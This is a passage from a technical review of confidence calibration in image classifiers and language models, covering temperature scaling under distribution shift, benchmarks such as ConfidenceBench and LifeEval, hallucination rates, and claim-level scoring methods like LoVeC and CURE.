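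For anyone choosing a method, the most useful result is that rankings on familiar data had almost no correlation, on average, with rankings on shifted data. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven methods by ECE on each kind of data and compared the two orders using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Over 30 comparisons, the correlation averaged −0.06, with 17 negative values and 13 positive. None of the positive values was statistically significant. This is weak evidence, since with seven methods only a very close match can reach significance, but the near-zero average strongly suggests that the best method on familiar data is not a reliable choice elsewhere.

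The paper's own method had the same problem. It trains a model to widen the gaps between the correct category's logit and the others while keeping those gaps even, to correct the underconfidence that most of the models showed on familiar data. It had the lowest ECE in ten of the twelve settings on familiar data, but in only four on shifted data. The two exceptions on familiar data were PLIP and QuiltNet on tissue slides. Both models were mainly overconfident, and the method raised PLIP's ECE from 0.070 to 0.099 and QuiltNet's from 0.062 to 0.086.

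Confidence scores can be unreliable on new categories, as they can on new scanners. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) tuned CLIP on some categories of everyday images and tested it on both those categories and new ones. CLIP was underconfident on the categories used for tuning and overconfident on the new ones, so no single temperature could correct both.

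Three more studies tested whether a temperature fitted on familiar images still helps after a shift. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two convolutional networks to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) on CheXpert, then tested them on MIMIC-CXR. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained simple classifiers of white blood cells on top of 15 pretrained networks and tested them on three other image collections, made with different microscopes in different laboratories. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers satellite images with artificial clouds.

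| Study | Shifted test | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Collapsed lung, ResNet-50 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Collapsed lung, DenseNet-121 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fluid around the lung, ResNet-50 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fluid around the lung, DenseNet-121 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
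| Sharma and Tapadiva | Blood cells, mean of 15 networks and 3 collections | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Cloudy satellite images, specialised networks | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Cloudy satellite images, general networks | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The correction made almost no difference anywhere. Networks pretrained on satellite images were much worse calibrated under cloud than general networks, whereas specialised models had the advantage in MVC-Bench.

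Zhang and colleagues emphasize a different measure, the average confidence of wrong predictions. It rose in all four of their cases, for example from 0.721 to 0.764 for ResNet-50 on fluid around the lung. This rise is unsurprising because the fitted temperatures, between 0.75 and 0.82, raised the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The experiment does add a medical case in which networks looked underconfident on familiar images and the resulting correction brought no benefit on unfamiliar ones. But this evidence rests on only 202 familiar images, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues had 23,086 from the same collection for validation.

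Their analysis of individual predictions is more informative. DenseNet-121 correctly identified a collapsed lung with high confidence in 18 cases, and in 15 of them a heat map placed the main evidence in the upper right of the lung area. The maps highlighted the same area for all eight of its confident false alarms. The researchers suspect that the network had learned where collapsed lungs tend to appear in CheXpert instead of what they look like. A shortcut like this produces high scores on healthy patients, and adjusting the temperature cannot separate those scores from the justified ones. The researchers acknowledge that heat maps from a few dozen images are only suggestive.

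In the blood-cell study, calibration was much worse on unfamiliar images. The classifiers had an ECE of 0.004 on familiar images, though this may be too low because images of the same patient could be in both the training and the test set. On the other collections, ECE averaged 0.35 and log loss 3.2. Giving each of the five cell types a probability of 20% every time would have produced a log loss of 1.6, so the confidence scores were worse than no information. All 15 networks were pretrained, several of them on blood cells. Pretraining may give better calibration than training from scratch, as Roschewitz and colleagues found, but still leave it far too poor to use.

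The classifiers were already calibrated on familiar images, so the fitted temperature was close to 1 and could not help here. When Sharma and Tapadiva instead fitted the temperature on labelled images from the new collection, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.07. This is a best case, because a new laboratory usually lacks such labels, but it shows that much of the error was correctable.

They also tried methods that need no labels. One common approach rescales the network's internal measurements so that their averages and spread on the new images match those on the old images. This worked when every cell type was equally common, but real blood contains mostly neutrophils. With a realistic mix, the rescaling corrected for the abundance of neutrophils as if it were an effect of the microscope, which made classification worse. A version that gives each predicted cell type equal weight improved average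 accuracy in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix. Combined with the temperature from the familiar images, it reduced ECE to 0.25, which is still about 60 times the value on familiar images.

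## General question tests for language models and the effect of difficulty

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model will answer almost any question and give a confidence score on request, so test designers must choose what to ask. Their choice can determine whether a model looks overconfident. ConfidenceBench (2026) mixes four kinds of question that models get wrong for different reasons. LifeEval (2026) repeats one question and changes only its difficulty.

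### Two hundred private questions

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug that has a hole in the bottom and is turned over onto a table. Mathematics questions need several exact steps, so one slip gives a plausible wrong answer. Word-lookup questions are about specific words in a text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. The last category has questions whose answers are meant to be unknowable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026.

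The model picks one of four options and gives the probability that its choice is right as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 25 as a random guess. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers computed the Brier score from the stated probabilities.

They keep the questions private because published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on the answer to the kiosk question would answer correctly with high confidence, so the question would no longer test how a model behaves when it has no way to work out the answer.

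The drawback is that outsiders can't check the questions for errors or hints, which matters for the unknowable ones. The better models usually gave about 25% confidence on these but were right far more often, which shouldn't be possible if the questions are truly unknowable. Perhaps some options were more likely than others, for instance because kiosks in Madrid tend to have certain colours. The researchers count the result as underconfidence and consider it preferable to overconfidence.

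### How a fairly accurate model can lose to a guesser

The researchers compare each model with a calibrated-random baseline, a guesser that picks one of the four options at random and always states 25%. It is right a quarter of the time, so its expected Brier score is

$$0.25 \times (0.25-1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25-0)^2 = 0.1875.$$

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser, although all five were right more than half the time. Overconfidence is one reason, but a well-calibrated model can also score worse than the guesser. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The guesser scores better because its outcomes are more predictable. It is usually wrong, and its stated 25% reflects that. A model that always states its own accuracy scores better than the guesser only if that accuracy is above 75% or below 25%.

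A fairer comparison for each model is therefore the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy, which the fourth column gives.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
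| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
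| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pass by this standard because their confidence scores do better than a constant would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro matches the constant. Its scores carry information, but its ECE of 0.198 means that miscalibration adds at least 0.039 (0.198 squared) to its Brier score. Recalibration could therefore lower its Brier score to about 0.174, which is better than the constant's.

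Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed badly. Nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its high-confidence answers were not much more accurate than the rest. It was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score. The Gemini model answered more questions correctly, while the Claude model's scores separated right answers from wrong ones better. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had the lowest ECE. The researchers note that two models beat the volunteer's Brier score, but the margin of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model.

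### Size and reasoning effort

In each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.6 (0.103 versus 0.145), and Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowly beat Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers conclude that size and reasoning effort both improve calibration, but the GPT-5 results only partly support this. GPT-5 scored worse at low effort than at standard effort, but high effort did not improve the score further. The smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano scored better than the full model at low effort.

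The researchers also say that newer models are not always better calibrated. Their evidence is that Flash-Lite, a small model, did worse than the older and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison mixes age with size. They also tested several Claude releases of similar rank, and each new release did better than the one before, partly because its accuracy was higher. Opus went from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103, and Sonnet from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145.

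### Guessing an age at death

On most benchmarks, the only way to measure a question's difficulty is to count how many models get it wrong. This can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. If a tester then labels those 20 questions "hard", the model appears to have been 80% confident on hard questions and got none of them right.

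In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use questions whose difficulty can be calculated from public statistics. In their LifeEval test, a model is told, for example, that an American man has lived at least 25 years. It must predict his age at death and give the probability that the prediction is correct to within a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Varying the sex, the age already reached and the margin gives 808 questions.

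US life tables give $q_i$, the probability that a person who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For someone who has reached age $a$, the probability that a guess $k$ is within $r$ years is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j),$$

where $S_i$ is the probability of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. For example, if 3% of men who reach 25 die at 77, 3% at 78 and 3% at 79, then a guess of 78 is within one year of the truth with probability 9%. A model that states 35% for this guess is overconfident by 26 points.

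Each of these questions has a true probability to compare with the stated one, unlike an ordinary question. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. On average, the best guess would be correct 56.8% of the time, and no model can exceed that rate.

The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on LifeEval and five existing question sets. They published their analysis plan beforehand but decided later to score by true probability. Across all six sets, they report that the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. On LifeEval, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Their stated confidence was 34.2% against a true probability of 9.6% when the allowed error was one year, and 80.5% against 92.0% when it was twenty years.

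Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does, so it ends up too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones.

### The same model on a hard and an easy test

The extreme case is a model that says 80% whatever the question. Suppose it takes two tests of 100 questions each.

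| Test | Stated confidence | Right answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80% | 60 of 100 | Overconfident by 20 points |
| Easy | 80% | 95 of 100 | Underconfident by 15 points |
| Both together | 80% | 155 of 200 | Overconfident by 2.5 points |

The model behaved the same way both times, and only the questions changed. A benchmark that mixed the two sets of questions equally would give it an ECE of just 0.025.

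Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, came close to this on LifeEval. Its mean confidence was 79.8%, and each extra point of difficulty added almost exactly one point of overconfidence, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The table shows this slope for several models. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell by one point for each extra point of difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that confidence did not change with difficulty. The last column shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 found strong evidence in a model's written reasoning that the model was using the actual life-table values.

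| Model | Type | Mean true probability | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope | Used life-table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.3% |
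| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0.0% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had much better confidence scores than chat models, even though all the models in the table guessed about equally well. Part of the advantage came from memory, because three of the five reasoning models often recalled the data table the researchers had used to compute the answers. But the two Claude reasoning models almost never recalled it and still had lower ECEs and slopes than GPT-4o. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only the answers that showed no sign of recall.

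### What this means for comparing tests and subjects

The effect also appeared in the existing question sets. GPT-4o was right on 97% of a set of science questions and stated 92%. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test it was right on only 36% and still stated 86%. GPT-o3 solved 97% of the same puzzles and stated 82%. A tester who used only the puzzles would call GPT-4o wildly overconfident and GPT-o3 underconfident, and both verdicts would be correct for that test. Difficulty depends on the model as well as on the question. (The puzzle results are rough, since they include only the 86 of 230 questions that every model answered in a usable form.)

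A model may appear overconfident about law and underconfident about biology only because the law questions were harder. Difficulty may also explain differences between benchmarks from different years, or why a new model looks less overconfident than an old one on a test that has become easy for it. Testers should always report accuracy alongside calibration, and comparisons between subjects are more convincing when accuracy is similar in both. Where that isn't possible, testers can split the questions by a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's own answers, and check how far its confidence falls as the questions get harder.

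The hard-easy effect does not always hold. On ConfidenceBench, the unknowable questions were the hardest for the volunteer, who got 28% right, yet the better models were underconfident on them. These questions look unanswerable, and the prompt gives a number to report when guessing. Overconfidence is more likely when a question looks ordinary but the model's answer is wrong.

### Eighty models on one exam

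Both tests cover few models. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper compared confidence measured from token probabilities, from numbers the models stated, and from hedging words such as "probably", which a second language model converted into a score.

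Larger models generally had better ECE and AUROC scores, though the gains levelled off. In the Qwen3 series, the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with larger ones, while the two smallest were often close to random guessing. The hard-easy effect could produce part of this pattern, at least for ECE. If every model's confidence is about 90%, the most accurate model will have the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy.

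But that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but was poorly calibrated. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was right only 67% of the time, about 15 points less than GPT-4.1, yet had some of the best confidence scores by all three methods. Reasoning helped, as it did on LifeEval. It improved calibration markedly and discrimination a little.

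Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and AUROC, most clearly for hedging words. AUROC was over 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. A general difference in difficulty would not directly produce this gap, because AUROC ignores the overall level of confidence. But ranking is easier in a subject that mixes very easy and very hard questions, and the study does not rule out this explanation.

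Hedging words gave the best results overall, but this finding is less secure. The researchers checked the second model's judgments only on a small scale. They also noticed that it gave low confidence to garbled answers from small models. Because such answers are usually wrong, this made the small models look better at ranking their answers than they were.

Michael and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models overconfident, because people may prefer answers that sound sure. Tao and colleagues, however, found that training after the initial stage improved both ECE and AUROC in Qwen3 models. That training includes more than human ratings, and they made the before-and-after comparison only for Qwen3.

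### The strongest models of late 2026

Newer models have since replaced all the models in these three studies. Several published results for the newer models bear on confidence, but they measure wrong answers, not stated probabilities. The main source is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" excludes the questions a model answered correctly and measures how often the model answered the rest wrongly instead of declining to answer. If a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 4.2% means that it answered 21 wrongly and declined to answer 479.

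Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in November 2026, the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on this test and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). High accuracy does not guarantee a low hallucination rate. Fable 5, an earlier version, also ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*. In June 2026, Fable 5's hallucination rate was 48% and GPT-5.5's was 86%, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026).

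A low rate of wrong answers shows that a model is cautious, but not that it is calibrated. A model that declines to answer whenever it is less than 95% certain will make few mistakes even if the answers it marks as 95% certain are right 99% of the time, and it will withhold many answers that would have been right. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, which left its net score slightly lower. That could happen with no change in how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

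The developer's safety report for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after expert teams had used it for research planning (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model overrated how new small variations on existing work were. This is calibration in the everyday sense, since the passage gives no probabilities to compare with outcomes.

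Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best score was 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 4 December 2026). Questions like these could also test calibration if the models had to state their confidence, but the test would need many questions. If a model is right 99% of the time, 200 questions will produce about two errors, too few to tell whether its stated confidence should have been 99% or 97%.

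## Long texts written by AI and confidence in each claim

The tests described so far mark each answer as right or wrong, but a biography or research summary usually contains both true and false claims. Researchers therefore score the claims in such texts one by one, as well as scoring the whole text. If a model writes 20 claims, 17 of them true, and scores the text at 85%, the score is accurate, but readers can't tell from it which three claims to distrust. Treating the score as the probability that the whole text is true doesn't help either, because that probability falls as the text gets longer. Twenty independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only a 36% chance of all being true.

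### Five claims about an invented botanist

Suppose a model writes: "Marta Velin was born in Graz in 1911. She studied botany in Vienna, kept bees and died in 1987." A tester would take four steps.

1. Split the text into claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) requires each claim to state a single fact, to be checkable and to make sense without the rest of the text. The first sentence therefore becomes two claims, and "she" becomes "Marta Velin".
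2. Attach a confidence score to each claim. The model can state it while writing or when asked afterwards. Alternatively, the tester can have the model write more biographies of the same person and count how many support the claim.
3. Check each claim against a source such as an encyclopedia, and label it supported, contradicted or unknown. A second language model often does this, and makes some mistakes of its own.
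4. Compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC over the claims, as for ordinary answers.

| Claim | Confidence | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Graz | 0.9 | Supported |
| Born in 1911 | 0.9 | Contradicted (1914) |
| Studied botany in Vienna | 0.6 | Supported |
| Kept bees | 0.8 | Unknown |
| Died in 1987 | 0.6 | Supported |

These calculations exclude the claim about bees, which the source doesn't mention. The other four claims have a mean confidence of 0.75 and three are true, so the text looks perfectly calibrated as a whole, but the individual claims are poorly calibrated. Only one of the two claims at 0.9 is true, while both claims at 0.6 are, so each group is off by 0.4 and ECE is 0.40. The Brier score is 0.285, worse than the 0.1875 that the model would get by giving every claim 0.75. AUROC is only 0.17 because the one false claim is tied for the highest confidence.

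ECE also depends on how the tester treats unknown claims. If the tester counts the claim about bees as false, ECE rises to 0.48. This example uses four claims to illustrate the arithmetic, but a real test pools hundreds or thousands from many texts because four are too few to measure a model's calibration.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), an early study of this approach, found the same cancelling of errors in real texts. It asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, whether each claim in its own biographies was true. ECE was 0.083 when the study compared each text's average confidence with its share of true claims, but 0.248 when it compared the confidence in each claim with whether that claim was true. Averaging alone explains some of this difference. If all texts have the same number of claims, the Brier score for whole texts can't be higher than the one for claims,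 because the square of an average error is never larger than the average of the squared errors. Scores for whole texts therefore can't be compared with scores for claims.

Pooling claims from many texts can hide a different weakness. A model may give high scores to everything it writes about famous people and low scores to everything it writes about obscure ones. Its AUROC over the pooled claims will be high even if its scores don't separate true claims from false ones within any one biography, which is what a reader needs them to do.

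Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, distinguish AUROC within texts from AUROC across them. Their benchmark, SALT, uses computer-generated tasks with one exact long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, so a program can check every number without a fact-checker. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly using confidence scores based on token probabilities. These scores often failed to separate right from wrong for single items but did better for whole lines. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy but made the confidence ranking worse, whereas Tao and colleagues had found that it slightly improved the ranking on exam questions.

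### A benchmark of 685,000 long responses

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, February 2026) reports a much larger test, but it scores only the final answer in each response, not the individual claims. The responses are long because the models reason step by step before answering. When the researchers tried extracting claims, they often got tens or hundreds of trivial ones from a single response, and checking each would have cost too much.

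The questions come from seven datasets. Four are multiple-choice: MMLU (general exams), ARC (school science), SciQ (science) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Three require calculation: GSM8K and SVAMP (word problems) and SciBench (college-level science). The researchers took 250 questions from each dataset, counting ARC's easy and hard parts separately, and sampled ten responses to every prompt. For multiple-choice questions, each model labeled the four options separately as correct or incorrect. Twelve open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss, produced the 685,000 responses.

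| Method | Where the score comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | The model states a probability after answering | A few high values, with little relation to accuracy in most models |
| P(True) | The model labels its answer true or false, and the probability of "true" is the score | Close to 0 or 1 in most models, with no useful relation to accuracy |
| Claim-conditioned probability | For each token, the share of probability on alternatives that keep the meaning, multiplied over the response | Close to 0 for long responses |
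| Answer frequency | The share of the ten responses that give the same answer | Well calibrated |

Claim-conditioned probability failed because, like any product of token scores, it shrinks as the response gets longer. The method was designed for single claims, so this result doesn't count against using it for them. Verbalised confidence skewed high, and in the instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests but not to reason at length first) it had no meaningful relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially gpt-oss on GPQA and SciBench.

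Answer frequency clearly performed best, but the test favors it because numbers are easier to compare than paragraphs. The multiple-choice format also helps, since a model that rejected every option would give the same answer every time and still be right about three options in four. However, the method also did well on the calculation questions, where this second advantage doesn't apply.

The benchmark's results also show how ECE can mislead. In a separate experiment, the models chose an answer letter directly, and the researchers used the letter's probability as the score. Most instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter. When almost every score is close to 1, ECE mostly measures the error rate, so a model that gets most questions right has a low ECE even if its scores are no more informative than a constant. Müller and colleagues show two calibration plots from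 their own data. Accuracy rises with confidence in the first plot and has no meaningful relation to it in the second, yet the second has the lower ECE and only a slightly worse AUROC. They recommend using ECE only alongside calibration plots and other measures.

### Trivia answers that repeat the same mistake

In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues reported almost the opposite ranking of methods in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, and dropped one whose answer was disputed. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer. The researchers then sampled three more answers and counted how many agreed with the first.

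| Model | AUROC, verbalised | AUROC, agreement | ECE, verbalised | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.956 | 0.765 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.937 | 0.790 | 0.048 | 0.144 |

Agreement did worse because the models repeated some of their mistakes. All three extra answers supported four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Even if the extra answers had unanimously supported all 90 of DeepSeek's right answers, the four repeated errors would have kept agreement's AUROC at 0.78 or below.

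The same paper includes a small audit of biographies, which did not test agreement. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave each claim a confidence score. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12. Confidence averaged 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.884. With only five contradicted claims, each one accounts for a fifth of the comparisons behind that AUROC.

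The high confidence on false claims that Meyer and colleagues stress doesn't show that the model was overconfident, because even with a well-calibrated model, about one in six claims scored at 0.83 would be false. Across the 88 claims that could be settled using Wikipedia, average confidence was 0.914 and 94% were true, so the model was slightly underconfident. If the 12 unsettled claims were all false, only 83% of the 100 would be true, and the model could be overconfident instead.

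### Why the two studies disagree about agreement

The task probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The unit scored can't explain it, because both compared the methods on one final answer per question. A model that makes a mistake in a calculation will often make a different one next time and get a different number, so agreement between repeated answers is a good sign. Agreement is weaker evidence for factual questions, because a model that has learned a false fact will tend to repeat it.

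The number of samples may also matter. If a model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time, three further samples will all repeat it in 34% of cases, but nine will all repeat it in only 4%. Müller and colleagues used ten responses in total, while Meyer and colleagues used four. More samples wouldn't help detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares the two kinds of score on claims from biographies and gives some evidence on the role of the models. In the table, "agreement" is the share of extra biographies that support a claim, and "rating" is a score from 0 to 10 that the model gives when asked.

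| Model | ECE, agreement | ECE, rating | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.100 | 0.268 | 0.831 | 0.711 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.825 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.109 | 0.415 | 0.838 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.834 | 0.716 |

Agreement was about equally good in small and large models, but the large models' ratings were much better calibrated. So the strong verbalised scores in the September study may be due to its newer models. The 2024 results also show that agreement can work well on biographies.

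The writer of a biography chooses what to mention, so confidence in a claim depends on how samples that omit it are counted. Suppose that three of ten extra biographies of the same person support a claim, one contradicts it and six don't mention it. Counting all ten gives a confidence of 0.3, while counting only the four that mention it gives 0.75. For Llama 3 8B, the second method raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.100 to 0.374. Invented details seldom recur, so a claim's absence from other samples suggests that it was invented. Trivia questions lack this signal because every sample has to name an answer. However, measuring confidence by agreement favours bland statements, such as that a person is famous, because these appear in most samples.

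A single biography can contain both kinds of error. *DECK* (2026), which classifies false answers by consistency and confidence, gives the example of a common misconception that recurs across samples, alongside invented dates that vary between them. Checking for agreement between samples would catch the dates but miss the misconception. *DECK* also describes matching claims between samples as an open problem, because the samples reword and reorder them. The most useful next experiment would compare both kinds of score on the same biography claims, using current models and at least ten samples.

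### Doubt expressed in words

Ordinary AI text contains no confidence scores, only phrases such as "it is unclear whether". *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use such phrases in the right places. Texts are hard to compare when models choose different facts to write about, so each of the roughly 4,000 questions that call for long answers lists the facts to cover. A question about a film, for example, asks for its director, running time and awards. The benchmark also asks about each fact separately, and counts a fact as unknown to a model if none of the model's five short answers is right.

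Yang and colleagues prompted ten models, released between 2023 and 2024, to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. In their long answers, all ten did so for 6% or less of the facts they didn't know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly stated 96% of the facts it knew but hedged on only 1% of those it didn't know. GPT-4 hedged on the largest share of unknown facts, 6%, but only 14% of its hedges were about facts it didn't know. ECE can't be computed because each claim is either hedged or not, so Yang and colleagues report percentages like these. They show whether a model hedges on the right facts, but not how large its doubt should be.

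### Training models to score what they write

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence it writes. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in two ways. In the first, the model writes several texts and receives a reward that is high when its scores match a fact-checker's ratings and very low when it is confidently wrong. In the second, it learns from pairs of texts that differ only in their scores, which match the fact-checker's ratings in one text and are wrong in the other.

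For a fair comparison, every method also scored the same fixed texts. The main baseline was LUQ, which compares each sentence with other sampled texts. On biographies, LoVeC's reward training gave Llama an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.295 for LUQ, and a Brier score of 0.085, compared with 0.200. Ranking was nearly the same, with a rank correlation between confidence and truth of 0.647 for LoVeC and 0.638 for LUQ. LoVeC had the advantage of labelled training sentences, and recalibrating LUQ on such labels might close much of the gap in ECE. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the correct scores left ECE at 0.258, so labels alone were not enough to achieve LoVeC's calibration.

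LoVeC is also about 20 times faster than LUQ because it needs no extra samples. It doesn't make the text more accurate and isn't meant to. When the trained models wrote freely, their average factuality rating was 0.73 or 0.74, against 0.72 without training. Averaging LoVeC's scores with LUQ's improved the ranking on biographies from 0.674 to 0.725 but worsened ECE from 0.061 to 0.180, so the average is better for deciding what to check first, while LoVeC alone is better for users who need a probability.

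Scoring sentences rather than claims makes the numbers harder to interpret. A score of 5 may reflect the model's uncertainty about a single fact or its high confidence that half the sentence is wrong.

CURE, by Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, scores separate claims and also tries to make them more accurate. The model first reasons about the question, then lists claims with a confidence score for each. The system can drop those below a chosen threshold before it writes the final text. Training has three stages:

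- The model learns to list relevant, checkable claims in the required format.
- It learns to prefer corrected confidence scores over its original ones, with the claims unchanged.
- It receives a reward for true claims. This reward does not apply to the confidence scores, so the model can't earn more by raising them.

In the third stage, a true claim earns 0.4 and a false one costs 0.6. Including a claim with probability $p$ of being true therefore has an expected reward of

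$$0.4p - 0.6(1-p) = p - 0.6,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.6. This works like a cost threshold and teaches the model to leave out doubtful claims. Training confidence and accuracy with a single reward worked less well. As true claims became more common, giving everything a high score became the easy solution, and about 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9.

| CURE with Llama 3.1 8B | True claims | AUROC | ECE |
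|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (FactBench), after stage 1 | 78.1% | 0.605 | 0.157 |
| General questions (FactBench), after stage 3 | 84.4% | 0.667 | 0.136 |
| Biographies, untrained model | 45.7% | 0.691 | 0.124 |
| Biographies, after stage 1 | 49.2% | 0.618 | 0.438 |
| Biographies, after stage 3 | 65.9% | 0.676 | 0.189 |

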